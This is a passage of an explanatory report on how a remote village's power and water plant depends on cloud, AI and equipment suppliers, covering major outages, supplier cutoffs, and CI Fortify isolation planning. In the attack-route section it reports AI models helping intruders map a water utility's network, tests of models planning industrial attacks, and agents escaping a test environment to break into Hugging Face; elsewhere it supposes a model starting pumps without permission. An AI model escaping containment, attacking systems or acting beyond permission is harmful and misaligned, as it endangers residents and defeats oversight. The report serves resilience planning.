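A conflict can have a similar effect, because it may lead to a network attack, a new sanction and a delay in shipping parts. Failures can also coincide by chance. The Congressional Research Service report *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage the day before a faulty security update crashed computers around the world.

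When suppliers' failures overlap, total downtime for the year falls. If the cloud region and the model provider failed only while the satellite link was already down, the AI would be unavailable for 44 hours a year instead of 105, but the settlement would be no safer in a storm. A utility comparing suppliers should therefore ask when each failure happened and how long it lasted, as well as the total hours.

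### Three technical outages

Recent failures at large technology companies show how long such outages last and what survives them.

| | CrowdStrike | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2024 | 19–20 October 2025 | 12–13 November 2026 |
| Duration | Faulty update withdrawn after 78 minutes, but recovery took up to ten days | About 14.5 hours | About a day |
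| Who was affected | 8.5 million Windows devices, including those of airlines and hospitals | Thousands of websites and apps | Users in 74 countries, including governments, courts and police |
| What kept running | Mac and Linux computers, US grid operations | Servers that were already running | Most Teams chats and meetings |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' own computers and receives frequent small updates. One update contained 21 input fields where the software expected 20, and the mismatch crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and computers that were off or disconnected during that time were unaffected. People still had to repair the computers that had already crashed, at first by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods three days later. About 99% of its sensors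 were online again by 29 July.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. It caused so much disruption because many of those machines belonged to companies that run critical services.

If an update of this kind crashed the plant computers at all 20 of the operations centre's sites, the person on duty would have to talk each local operator through the repair. At half an hour per site, the last village would wait ten hours. The delay would matter little if the computers only gave advice, but if they also ran the pumps, mains would begin to freeze after four hours.

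The American power supply held up well during the CrowdStrike failure. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, told Public Power Current that grid operations were not affected. Slides from the Northeast Gas Association also list no impact on energy delivery or telecommunications, although emergency dispatchers in three states had to work manually. According to an opinion post on Energy Central, a rule that requires electric utilities to test updates before installing them helped, because it meant they didn't allow automatic updates. But according to the same post, backup control centres would probably have kept the power on anyway, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

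CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but that choice did not cover the small updates. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over those. A village utility that believes it has turned off automatic updates may have turned off only some of them.

### How a repair can take longer than the fault

The AWS failure began in a program that updates network addresses. AWS runs several copies of it so that one can take over from another. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely, with no address in northern Virginia, and the automation could not repair the error.

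Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, the system that starts new servers had fallen so far behind that it could not catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. New servers did not start normally until the following afternoon. An AI service already running on its own server might have continued to answer the settlement, but one that needed extra servers to handle a rush of requests, as it might during a storm, could not have started them.

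The failure also affected customers outside Virginia, some of whom could not sign in to the AWS management console in other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, an AWS database for analysis, could not run queries anywhere in the world with their AWS credentials, though accounts stored in the database itself still worked. Customers also could not open support cases for nearly three hours. A utility with no systems in Virginia could therefore have been unable to log in or ask AWS for help.

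The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* lists Signal and Snapchat among the thousands of apps and sites that crashed or worked less well during an AWS outage of about 14.5 hours. A cloud region that works 99.8% of the time can be down for 17.5 hours a year, and this outage would use up most of that.

In the Microsoft outage, the automatic safety measures spread the fault. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes the company's preliminary report. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a fix on the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service. The fix worked for more than three months, but it could make newer servers with many processor cores freeze under heavy load. Microsoft had tested it on smaller machines with different traffic.

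On 12 November, an unrelated fault had already disabled nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity. If the remaining servers shared the load evenly, each carried about 16% more than usual. Microsoft had also moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier. When American offices reached their busiest period, some servers locked up and the system sent their traffic to the healthy ones, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. Barriers meant to confine the failure to one region did not work, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

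All the waiting traffic reached the restarted servers at once. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were little help, because the faulty change was months old. Engineers had to restore the earlier code and bring servers back in batches.

The settlement's calculation treated supplier failures as independent events with a constant probability, but in this outage each failed server made the next failure more likely. A utility that had paid for service from two Microsoft regions could have lost both within two hours.

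Some organisations kept working by falling back on older methods. ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes British police who could not receive crime reports online and asked people to phone in urgent ones. A court in Manchester had no such fallback and sent a jury home.

### When the supplier stops the service on purpose

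In all three outages, the supplier wanted to restore service and had engineers working on it. A supplier may also stop serving a customer deliberately, in which case there may be nothing to repair.

A government can decide that a supplier is unsuitable. Logistics Viewpoints' *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI developer Anthropic challenged a US Defense Department assessment that parts of its technology could pose supply chain risks for government users. A finding like this about a utility's AI provider might force the utility to change systems in the middle of winter if it receives public money or supplies a military site, even if it is not a party to the dispute.

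The risk is greater when the supplier is in another country. In *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council issue brief, Brackett (2026) lists coercion and strategic dependency among the growing threats to the supply of AI. ABC News reported that after the Microsoft outage, some lawmakers outside the United States argued that their countries rely too much on American technology. A second supplier gives little protection from a legal order if both are subject to the same law.

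Equipment makers can have more direct control. The settlement's solar panels feed an inverter, which converts their current into the kind its homes use. A maker that can correct the inverter's software remotely can probably also shut the inverter down. It might do so because of an unpaid bill, or because a dealer sold the unit in a country the maker doesn't serve. CrowdStrike accidentally disabled 8.5 million machines through a channel its customers had accepted for good reasons, and a maker could deliberately use the same kind of channel to disable an inverter.

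### Changes by AI developers

AI developers change their products more often than pump makers do, sometimes for safety reasons. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, a utility that had planned its winter around the model would have had to change its plans, although plants running older models lost nothing.

Withdrawing a model that is already in use would be more serious. If a developer discovers that its model is starting pumps without permission, it ought to switch the model off, and the settlement should want it to. But the developer will time the shutdown according to what the model has done elsewhere, so the settlement could lose the model during a cold spell.

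Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, expects the AI market to suffer a correction at some point, and asks what would happen to a plant if an AI application or its data then became unavailable overnight. He advises operators to ask their AI suppliers what continuity commitments they will make. The correction is a forecast, and Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. But his advice is easy to follow, and a supplier's refusal to make any commitment would be informative. A commitment from a bankrupt company may be worth little, so the operator also needs to know whether the plant can run without the product.

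The planned retirement of a model can also do harm, even if the replacement is better. Showing that an AI is accurate enough to restart a generator in a storm takes nearly 40 correct storm decisions in a row. If each of the 20 sites has two such decisions in a winter, together they need a whole winter without a mistake. If the developer then replaces the model in July, the record applies to a model that is no longer in use. Replaying old faults to the new model would help, but the sites would still have no experience of it in a real storm. The AI might therefore never qualify to act in storms, however good each version was.

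Equipment software may also become harder to keep up to date. Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, expects many companies to focus on securing current and future versions of their software and drop older ones. He warns infrastructure operators to expect a glut of unsupported software and firmware (the programs built into devices). The maker of a village's 15-year-old controller could stop fixing its security flaws even if the device still works well.

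### Supplier access as an attack route

Each company that can reach the plant remotely gives attackers another possible way in. Suppose five outside companies have accounts on the settlement's systems, and each has a 2% chance each year of losing control of its account to an intruder. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. The local operator can't see how well any of the five protects its staff's passwords. A single account may also give access to all 20 sites, so one theft could affect every village the operations centre monitors.

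Attackers have already used AI to try to get from a water utility's office network to its plant. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports on a campaign against Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026, which the companies Dragos and Gambit Security analysed. One target was the Monterrey area's water utility. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and Claude identified, without prompting, a system that was connected to the operational technology and might be critical. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruders had compromised the plant.

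The attackers in WaterWorld were looking for a connection between the office network and the plant, which a remote supplier usually needs, although WaterWorld does not describe a supplier's account as the way in. According to Dragos, the AI made known kinds of attack much faster but did not invent new ones. That gives a village less reason to hope that its unusual equipment is not worth an attacker's time to study.

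Later attacks did affect services. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on American water systems in August 2026. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure. In some towns the attacks changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran had also caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown when Sabin wrote.

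Attacks on small power sources are a closer comparison with the settlement. Lee writes that in December 2025 a group Dragos calls ELECTRUM carried out the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy, hitting targets in Poland that included systems for managing renewable power. A village's solar panels and battery are also distributed energy equipment.

AI models may soon be able to plan such attacks reliably. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports tests in which the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos sells protection against such attacks and did not name the models. The models received information about their targets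 and only had to plan the attacks, so these figures don't show how often an attack on a working plant would succeed.

The intruder might even be an AI agent that nobody sent to attack the plant. *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary in SC Media, recounts how agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, carrying out 17,600 actions over about four and a half days. Simonovich calls this and a separate incident involving Anthropic's models near-misses for infrastructure, since the agents seem to have attacked as a side effect of pursuing other goals. An AI supplier with a standing connection to a water plant should have to show that its test agents cannot reach that connection.

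These threats make it hard to decide when to install updates. CrowdStrike's failure is an argument for waiting until other customers have tried an update. But Simonovich argues that operators must install security fixes faster, because AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while companies take months to discover an attack and recover from it. How long to wait depends largely on whether outsiders can reach the device. If the boiler's controller has no outside connection, the settlement can leave its updates for a specialist's summer visit. The computer that connects to the satellite needs security fixes within days, and the settlement has to accept that one of them may crash it.

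### The argument about concentration

The Carnegie Endowment's study of December 2026 is about the United States as a whole, but parts of its argument apply more strongly to a village. Pendleton and colleagues start from their earlier work on cloud computing, which warned of systemic risk when a few very large companies hold the information and systems that daily life depends on. They think several large cloud outages have since confirmed the warning. AI adds to the concentration because private investment in it also goes mainly to a few companies.

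They also point out that the dependence is mutual, because AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. At the settlement, this could leave the operator without help within minutes. If the generator trips and the battery is flat, the satellite dish loses power, and the operator can't reach the AI that was supposed to help restart the generator.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They conclude that protections are needed now, before changing course becomes too expensive. The comparison is persuasive about how hard it is to change course late. A village that has stopped training operators to run the plant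 by hand can't reverse that decision in the middle of an outage.

Kolasky, one of the study's three contributors, had already called in *From Code to Concrete* for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, so that the failure of one component doesn't become a systemwide outage. Microsoft's experience supports him but also suggests that such tests are hard to design, since its laboratory tests missed a fault that appeared only on larger machines under real traffic. Microsoft did not reproduce its own peak traffic, so a small utility has little chance of testing its suppliers' systems from outside.

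### The case for large suppliers

A strong argument for concentration is that the alternative may be worse for a small utility. AWS found the source of its failure in 50 minutes in the middle of the night, and CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes. The settlement has one trained operator, who may be asleep, and nobody who could diagnose a database fault.

Large suppliers are also better able to resist attackers. Sabin, reporting on the Frenos tests, notes that many infrastructure operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt an essential service. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Those organisations were probably better run in other ways, and Dragos sells that monitoring. Even so, a village of 600 people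 is unlikely to hire a security team, while a supplier can spread the cost of one over thousands of customers.

Regulation doesn't solve this problem. According to Sabin, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity at American water utilities but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

Single points of failure also exist outside cloud companies. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*, attributes a nationwide halt to American flights in November 2026 to one router. Large suppliers are at least sometimes open about what went wrong, whereas a village utility's failures often leave no public account. AWS promises to publish an account of every failure that broadly and significantly affects customers, and to keep it available for at least five years. The Pragmatic Engineer complains that AWS's account of its October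 2025 failure did not explain why the repair took so long.

Suppose the settlement ran an AI model on a single computer in the plant, which broke down once every three years and took 72 hours to replace. It would lose an average of 24 hours a year, more than the 17.5 hours lost by the cloud region. But the remote AI also depends on the satellite link and the model provider, which bring its total to 105 hours a year. The local computer would lose less time than the remote AI because it depends on fewer companies, even though it is less reliable than the cloud region.

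It would also run a weaker model, of the kind that did much worse than the large ones in tests by Chen and colleagues. The settlement therefore has to choose between better advice and advice that is more likely to be available in a storm.

Both sides of this argument can be right. On an ordinary day, a large supplier will probably make fewer mistakes than a village could, and correct them faster. But in a crisis it may fail for thousands of customers at once, and a settlement of 600 people should not expect to be among the first to get help. The settlement can use the better service on ordinary days if its heating, circulation pumps and safety cut-outs never need a reply from outside. It would then lose advice and forecasts, but not heat, during the 105 hours a year when the remote AI is unavailable.

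## What a site needs to run cut off from its suppliers

If the example settlement loses its remote AI service for an afternoon, it misses some advice and a few forecasts. Governments now want utilities to prepare for isolation, which means running their vital systems while cut off from the internet, suppliers and all other networks. Isolation could last for months, and distant specialists could also be out of reach.

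### The CI Fortify guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, set the first target in October 2025. In *CI Fortify*, it asked operators of critical infrastructure to develop the ability to isolate their vital operational technology, and the systems it depends on, for three months while maintaining critical services. Operators should also be able to rebuild those systems completely from tested backups kept offline, in case isolation comes too late or fails.

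The three months are meant to make operators set priorities and are not a forecast. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, the agency's Heidi Hutchison explains that a business can manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that a three-month period forces it to work out which systems it really needs.

CISA launched an American version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants utilities to be able to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". The agency tells them to assume that telecommunications, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their operational technology.

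Given that last assumption, a site must be able to rebuild. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which attackers changed controllers' project files, falsified the data on operators' screens, and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. Disconnecting a plant after such an attack leaves the altered programs in place. An AI system reading the falsified data would also be misled, even if it ran on site.

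In July 2026 the Australian and American agencies, with partners including Britain and Canada, published a technical guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify – Advice for isolating vital systems*. It has six steps, which would look like this at the settlement:

1. Identify the vital systems. These are the generators, the battery, the boiler, the circulation pumps and their controllers.
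2. Identify critical customers and set a target for serving them. The clinic needs constant power, and every resident needs, say, 40 litres of water a day.
3. Group equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote accounts and the satellite link.
5. Separate the vital systems, so that they share no active network equipment with anything else, and build points where somebody can disconnect them.
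6. Write an isolation plan, test it, and keep a copy on paper.

All of this is advice. The agencies say that "must" in the July guide means best practice, and that operators should check their own legal obligations. The Australian Signals Directorate has no enforcement powers, and Hutchison told iTnews that the Department of Home Affairs would decide what, if anything, becomes mandatory. In the United States, the law firm Crowell & Moring, which sells advice on the subject, calls the initiative non-binding in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), but expects it to be hard to ignore after an incident.

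### What to disconnect first

The agencies recommend isolating a plant in stages as the threat grows, and agreeing beforehand what will trigger each stage. In their example, a fictitious electricity transmission company first blocks remote workers from the operational technology, then blocks remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts all links between the plant and other company networks, then lower-priority links to other utilities, and finally isolates the plant completely.

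This order suits a company with engineers on its premises. At the settlement, the first stage would remove the operations centre, the specialists' view of the plant and possibly the hosted AI, leaving one operator. A better order for the settlement would keep the most useful help for longest:

| Stage | What the operator disconnects | Possible trigger | Help that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers' remote accounts | An official warning about the plant's type of controller | Operations centre and hosted AI |
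| 2 | The office computer and all incoming commands | A command that nobody admits sending | Readings still go out, and advice comes back by telephone |
| 3 | Everything | An altered controller program or alarm setting | Voice calls, if they work, and people on site |

Stage 2 needs a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The agencies say data diodes may keep some information flowing during a long isolation, but warn that a badly deployed one can harm the plant's operation. A specialist would have to install and test the diode before the crisis.

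Voice calls matter because much of the specialist help in remote places already comes by telephone. A satellite phone or radio that shares nothing with the plant's network could preserve that help at every stage. Pinero (2026), in *What CI Fortify Asks Utilities to Spend*, complains that CISA tells utilities to plan for unreliable telecommunications without explaining how their staff should reach one another. He works for BlackBerry, which sells secure communications, but the complaint is fair. The settlement's two workers can talk in person, but they need a phone or radio to consult a boiler specialist two days away.

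The agencies concede that an organisation whose core operations depend on geographically dispersed sites may not be able to physically isolate each site completely. They advise such organisations to strengthen the boundaries of whatever must stay connected. If a link runs over a telecommunications company's network, the operator should treat that network as potentially hostile and encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device. CISA (2026) still describes physical isolation as the most risk-effective solution.

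The concession fits an operations centre that connects to 20 sites by satellite. But encryption doesn't help if the satellite fails or its owner stops the service. Each site is then isolated, whether or not anyone judged isolation feasible.

### Sixty hours of work a week

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) wrote its original guidance for large organisations, infrastructure and government. It warns that automated processes that cross from the isolated network to others will most likely have to be done by hand. It also lists staffing levels among the things that may make isolation difficult, but doesn't say how many people are enough.

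A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for illness or leave. The settlement has one full-time operator and a half-time helper, who provide 60 hours a week. Staffing one post continuously would need another 108 hours a week, or 2.7 more full-time people.

The pair could make rounds instead. Three two-hour rounds a day of the power station and the water plant take 42 hours a week and leave 18 for everything else. Even this schedule requires the settlement to give up some service. If a round of all the equipment took three hours, because it included the laundry, the workshops and a far branch of the water main with its own heaters, three rounds a day would take 63 hours a week, more than the 60 the pair has.

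| Work in an isolated week | Full service | Reduced service |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds a day | 63 hours | 42 hours |
| Water tests and disinfectant | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| Moving fuel and servicing generators | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Repairs | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| Meters, bills and reports | 8 hours | None |
| Total | 95 hours | 60 hours |

The settlement gets from 95 hours to 60 by closing the laundry and workshops, draining the far branch of the water main, and no longer reading meters. Households on that branch carry water from a heated tap until spring. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen told reporters that energy utilities can choose to supply one customer rather than another when capacity falls, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way. The operator can switch off power to the workshops, but has to drain pipes to reduce the water service, and those pipes may stay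 empty all winter.

The reduced week has no spare hours. If the operator is ill for a week, the helper's 20 hours cover fewer than half of the rounds. A third trained resident would bring the total to 100 hours a week, enough to restore full service.

Three evenly spaced rounds a day also leave the plant unattended for six hours at a time, and the mains begin to freeze after four. Fixed automation therefore has to start the standby pump, and an alarm has to reach the operator's house by wire or local radio, without relying on an outside network. About eleven residents, each giving ten hours a week, could also keep continuous watch. They would only need to read a few gauges and know whom to wake.

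A recent attack gives some evidence that small towns can run their water systems by hand for a short time. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News reports that Plymouth lost cellular communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept operating manually. Braham's treatment plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that Braham's outage lasted nearly two hours, but dates it to 13 July.

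The outcome was good, but it was July, so nothing was freezing, and state and federal specialists helped the towns. In a three-month isolation, two people might be unable to keep going after the first exhausting week. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quotes the security company Tenable as saying that small utilities typically have no dedicated staff to secure their operational technology. In the settlement, the people running the pumps by hand would also have to find out what an attacker had changed.

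### What local AI could contribute

An AI system on site would mainly monitor the readings while people sleep and help them diagnose faults when they can't reach a specialist. People would still have to inspect equipment in person, move fuel and take water samples.

The settlement needs only a small anomaly detector for the night watch, which a hosted model could help build in summer. If the pair trusted the detector enough to skip the night round, they would save 14 hours a week.

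False alarms would use up some of that saving. At the rate worked out earlier, a detector that checks once an hour would raise about 1.7 false alarms a week. If each took an hour to investigate, most of the saving would remain. But in a five-day cold spell with about 15 false alarms, investigating them would take about 15 hours and skipping five night rounds would save only ten, so the detector would add to the operator's work when the operator was most tired.

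An open-weight model running in the plant could take over some of the work of the telephone specialist. It could search the manuals, explain an alarm, or take the helper through a repair one observation at a time. The memory its files need is roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, needs 15 GB of memory plus some working space, which a good desktop computer can provide. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB at the same compression, which requires equipment that few villages could buy or maintain.

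Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer reads its memory. With the simplest kind of model, the computer must read all the parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word). An ordinary computer that reads 60 GB a second could produce at most four tokens a second from the 15 GB model, so a 400-token answer would take at least 100 seconds. A graphics processor that reads 600 GB a second could produce the same answer in about ten seconds. Either is fast enough for an operator with nobody else to ask.

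The computer needs little electricity. If it draws 50 watts while waiting and 300 watts for the two hours a day when it is answering, it uses about 153 kWh over 90 days. A diesel generator that produces 3.5 kWh per litre would burn about 44 litres to supply that, roughly what the whole settlement uses in an hour on reduced service. The computer still needs its own battery, because the operator may want help when the power station has stopped. A 1 kWh battery would run it for 20 hours while waiting, or just over three hours while answering.

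Accuracy is a greater obstacle. The small open-weight models that Chen and colleagues tested scored about a third as well as the best hosted model. The small model in AssetOpsBench did well on tasks about how equipment fails but badly on tasks about work orders, so a local model may be more useful for explaining a manual than for keeping maintenance records. Neither test measured how well a model guides a person through a repair. The settlement could measure the gap each autumn by giving the same 30 recorded faults to the hosted model and the local one.

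Isolation is no reason to give a weaker model more authority, because the site can still reach its local operator, even though the operations centre may be out of reach. Suppose the local model is right 70% of the time, and a tired operator who lives ten minutes away is right 90% of the time. By the earlier rule for acting or waiting, the model should wake the operator before any action that could add more than 50 minutes to an outage if it is wrong.

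### Keeping a local model without updates

A downloaded model keeps its abilities when nobody updates it. The supplier can't replace it in July and make the previous winter's test results useless, as it could with a hosted model. The settlement could keep the same model for several years and gradually learn which faults it diagnoses badly.

The plant will change, however. If a mechanic fits a different pump and nobody adds its manual to the files, the model will give instructions for the old pump. Somebody has to update the files after every repair, usually the operator, at the end of a long day's work.

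The agencies warn that isolated systems miss security updates, that outside experts see less of what is happening, and that people start carrying in files on USB sticks, which can contain malicious software. The computer that checks the sticks may also be out of date. The safest course during isolation is to add nothing to the AI's computer that the plant can run without.

The computer can also break. At the rate assumed earlier, one breakdown every three years, it has about an 8% chance of failing during a three-month isolation, when a replacement may not arrive. A spare computer kept on site, loaded with the same files, would cover most of that risk.

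### Three ways to arrange it

The settlement could run a local model all year, or it could use a hosted model while the link is up. If it uses a hosted model, it could switch to a local one when the link goes down or work without AI until the link returns.

| | Hosted AI with local fallback | Fully local AI | No AI in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on an ordinary day | Best available | Weaker | Best available |
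| Diagnosis in isolation | Weaker model, operator decides | Same model as usual | Operator, manuals and any working telephone |
| Work to maintain | Two systems | One system on site | Least |
| Main danger | The fallback is out of date when needed | Poorer advice all year | Inexperienced staff have nobody to ask |

The hosted model with a local fallback gives the best advice overall if someone maintains the fallback. A fallback that people use three times a year will tend to be out of date. Running both models on every fault would prevent this and show the operator where their advice differs.

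A fully local system makes sense where the link is poor all year or where the owner can't accept a foreign supplier. Most other sites would get weaker diagnoses all year just to avoid switching systems on the few days when the link is down.

Running without AI while cut off is a reasonable choice, particularly for a site with an experienced operator. Every site needs to be able to do it anyway, since the local computer may fail. If money is short, I would train the third resident before buying the computer.

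### A checklist with tests

Cruzes, writing about data centres, separates legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions and act on them. A village can own its inverter and still be unable to restart it without the maker's licence server, so each item in this checklist comes with a test that someone can carry out at the plant.

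| Item | What the settlement needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency list | Every outside service, what uses it, and how long the plant can do without it | Disconnect for a day and compare what fails with the list |
| Offline manuals and firmware | Paper instructions, and two offline copies of every manual, controller program and firmware file | The helper rebuilds a wiped spare controller without outside help |
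| Licences | At least 120 days of operation without contacting the maker | Move a disconnected spare's clock 100 days ahead and restart it |
| Fuel and chemicals | 90 days' supply at reduced service | Run at reduced service for a day and measure what the plant uses |
| Local accounts | Logins for the operator and the helper that need no outside server | Both log in with the link unplugged |
| Clocks | A time source on site | Check every clock after a week without outside time |
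| Contract terms | Written rights to run, repair and rebuild the equipment in isolation | The supplier demonstrates the equipment with remote access switched off |
| Source-code escrow | A deposit of source code, tools, keys and instructions | An independent engineer builds the program and runs it on a spare controller |
| Disconnection drill | A yearly test of the whole plant | Run for 72 hours on local resources alone |

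A full list of dependencies is hard to compile. The July guide includes shared storage, backup services, login servers, network address services, certificates and clocks among the links that can undermine isolation. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* says current practice probably falls well short of the guidance at electric utilities that use cloud-connected control systems or supplier-managed relays.

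Some dependencies cause problems only after weeks of isolation. A clock that drifts by two seconds a day will be off by three minutes after 90 days, enough to make a system reject login codes that change every 30 seconds. Digital certificates, which devices use to prove their identity to one another, expire on fixed dates. If each certificate lasts a year and the expiry dates fall at random, any given certificate has a 25% chance of expiring during a 90-day isolation. With five certificates, the chance that at least one expires is 76%.

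The licence test uses a spare device with its clock set forward because a short drill won't reveal these problems. The operator should ask the maker before changing the clock, since some licence software may treat the change as tampering and lock the device.

Remote villages may be better prepared than cities for an interruption in fuel deliveries. Suppose the settlement burns 1,500 litres a day in winter and no barge can reach it for six months. It already has to store 270,000 litres. The danger is that a crisis delays the first barge at the end of winter, when the tank is nearly empty. Covering another 90 days at a reduced rate of 1,000 litres a day would take 90,000 litres more, an increase of a third.

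Disinfectant is easier to store in quantity than diesel, but some kinds lose strength with age, so the operator has to use the oldest stock first. The agencies expect utilities to compete for fuel, chemicals and outside help in a crisis, so a village that orders after the crisis begins will be competing with cities.

### Contracts and escrow

A utility has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants equipment makers to remove barriers to isolation and recovery, so a buyer can reasonably ask for terms that do this. The contract should let the equipment keep running when it can't connect to the maker, forbid remote shutdown without the owner's written consent, and give the owner the right to keep copies of the firmware and restore them without permission. A contract for an AI service should also set a minimum notice period before the supplier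 retires a model, preferably long enough to cover the winter.

The July guide also recommends checking service agreements for priority support. The operator should ask how many other customers have been promised the same priority. If 300 utilities have it and the supplier employs ten engineers, the clause will be worth little in a regional crisis.

Under source-code escrow, a supplier deposits the human-readable code of its product with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The code is of little use without the tools that turn it into a working program, the keys that make the controller accept that program, and somebody able to do the work, which nobody in the settlement could do.

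Escrow would therefore help mainly in the following year. During the three months, a spare controller already loaded with the right program would help far more. An open-weight AI model reduces the need for escrow because the owner already has the model's files, but any proprietary software that connects the model to the plant would still need it.

### The disconnection drill

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some may miss dependencies. Matthew Rogers, a control systems expert at CISA, likewise says in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". He adds that organisations can start small, for example by checking whether employees can reach each other by backup methods.

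The settlement could disconnect for an hour in June, using only the radio and the satellite phone. It could then disconnect for eight hours in August and run a 72-hour drill in early October with a specialist on site.

October is a compromise between summer, when a drill wouldn't test the heating, and January, when it could wreck the plant. Without heat, the water plant would take about 55 hours to cool from 15°C to freezing if it were −5°C outside, but only 16 hours at −30°C. The milder weather therefore leaves time to reconnect if something fails, although the mains will still need close attention. The specialist should intervene only to prevent damage and note every question the operator would normally have asked by telephone.

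The drill should also record working hours. If the pair work 30 hours in the three days, that is a rate of 70 hours a week, and the plan for 60 is too low. They can then drop another service or find another person while there is still time.

Reconnecting is worth rehearsing separately. Before the plant goes back online, somebody has to install missed security updates, check the controllers against their known-good copies, and make sure the operations centre doesn't send commands left over from before the disconnection.

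### What it costs, and who pays

Pinero argues that the capital cost is lower than utilities fear, because listing equipment, mapping dependencies and practising recovery need little money. He thinks a utility with three operators could begin most of this without waiting for a new budget. Hutchison told iTnews that operators will need some investment and may have to change how their systems are built. Both can be right, since physically separating systems is expensive even if planning for it is not. But the settlement has half as many staff as the utility in Pinero's example, so even planning takes time away from maintenance.

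The example settlement's budget might look like this, with invented prices:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 90,000 litres of reserve fuel at $1.50 | $135,000 once |
| Two computers and separate network equipment, replaced every five years | $3,000 a year |
| A third trained resident, ten hours a week at $30 an hour | $15,600 a year |
| One twentieth of an engineer who prepares and tests all 20 sites | $7,500 a year |

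The yearly items come to $26,100, or about $44 per resident. This total is more than the roughly $22,000 per community Alaska spends on its travelling specialists. The reserve fuel costs another one-time $225 per resident, not including a larger tank. The settlement gets some of that money back if it ever uses the fuel.

Small utilities start at a financial disadvantage. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Find Innovative Ways to Support Rural and Small Water Systems* (2026) estimates the infrastructure needs of American water systems serving fewer than 3,300 people at $4,065 per person over 20 years, compared with $1,749 for the largest systems. At that rate, a village of 600 already needs about $122,000 a year for its water system alone. Federal money goes through state loan funds that many small utilities struggle to use. Only 7.1% of eligible water utilities received drinking water money from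 these funds between 2011 and 2020.

Free help may also be getting harder to find. In September 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was ending the assessments because of its workload. CISA is carrying out new assessments under CI Fortify, but POWER reports that infrastructure critical to defence comes first, so a village with no military base on its lines is unlikely to be assessed early. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that an exercise program is also coming but has no launch date.

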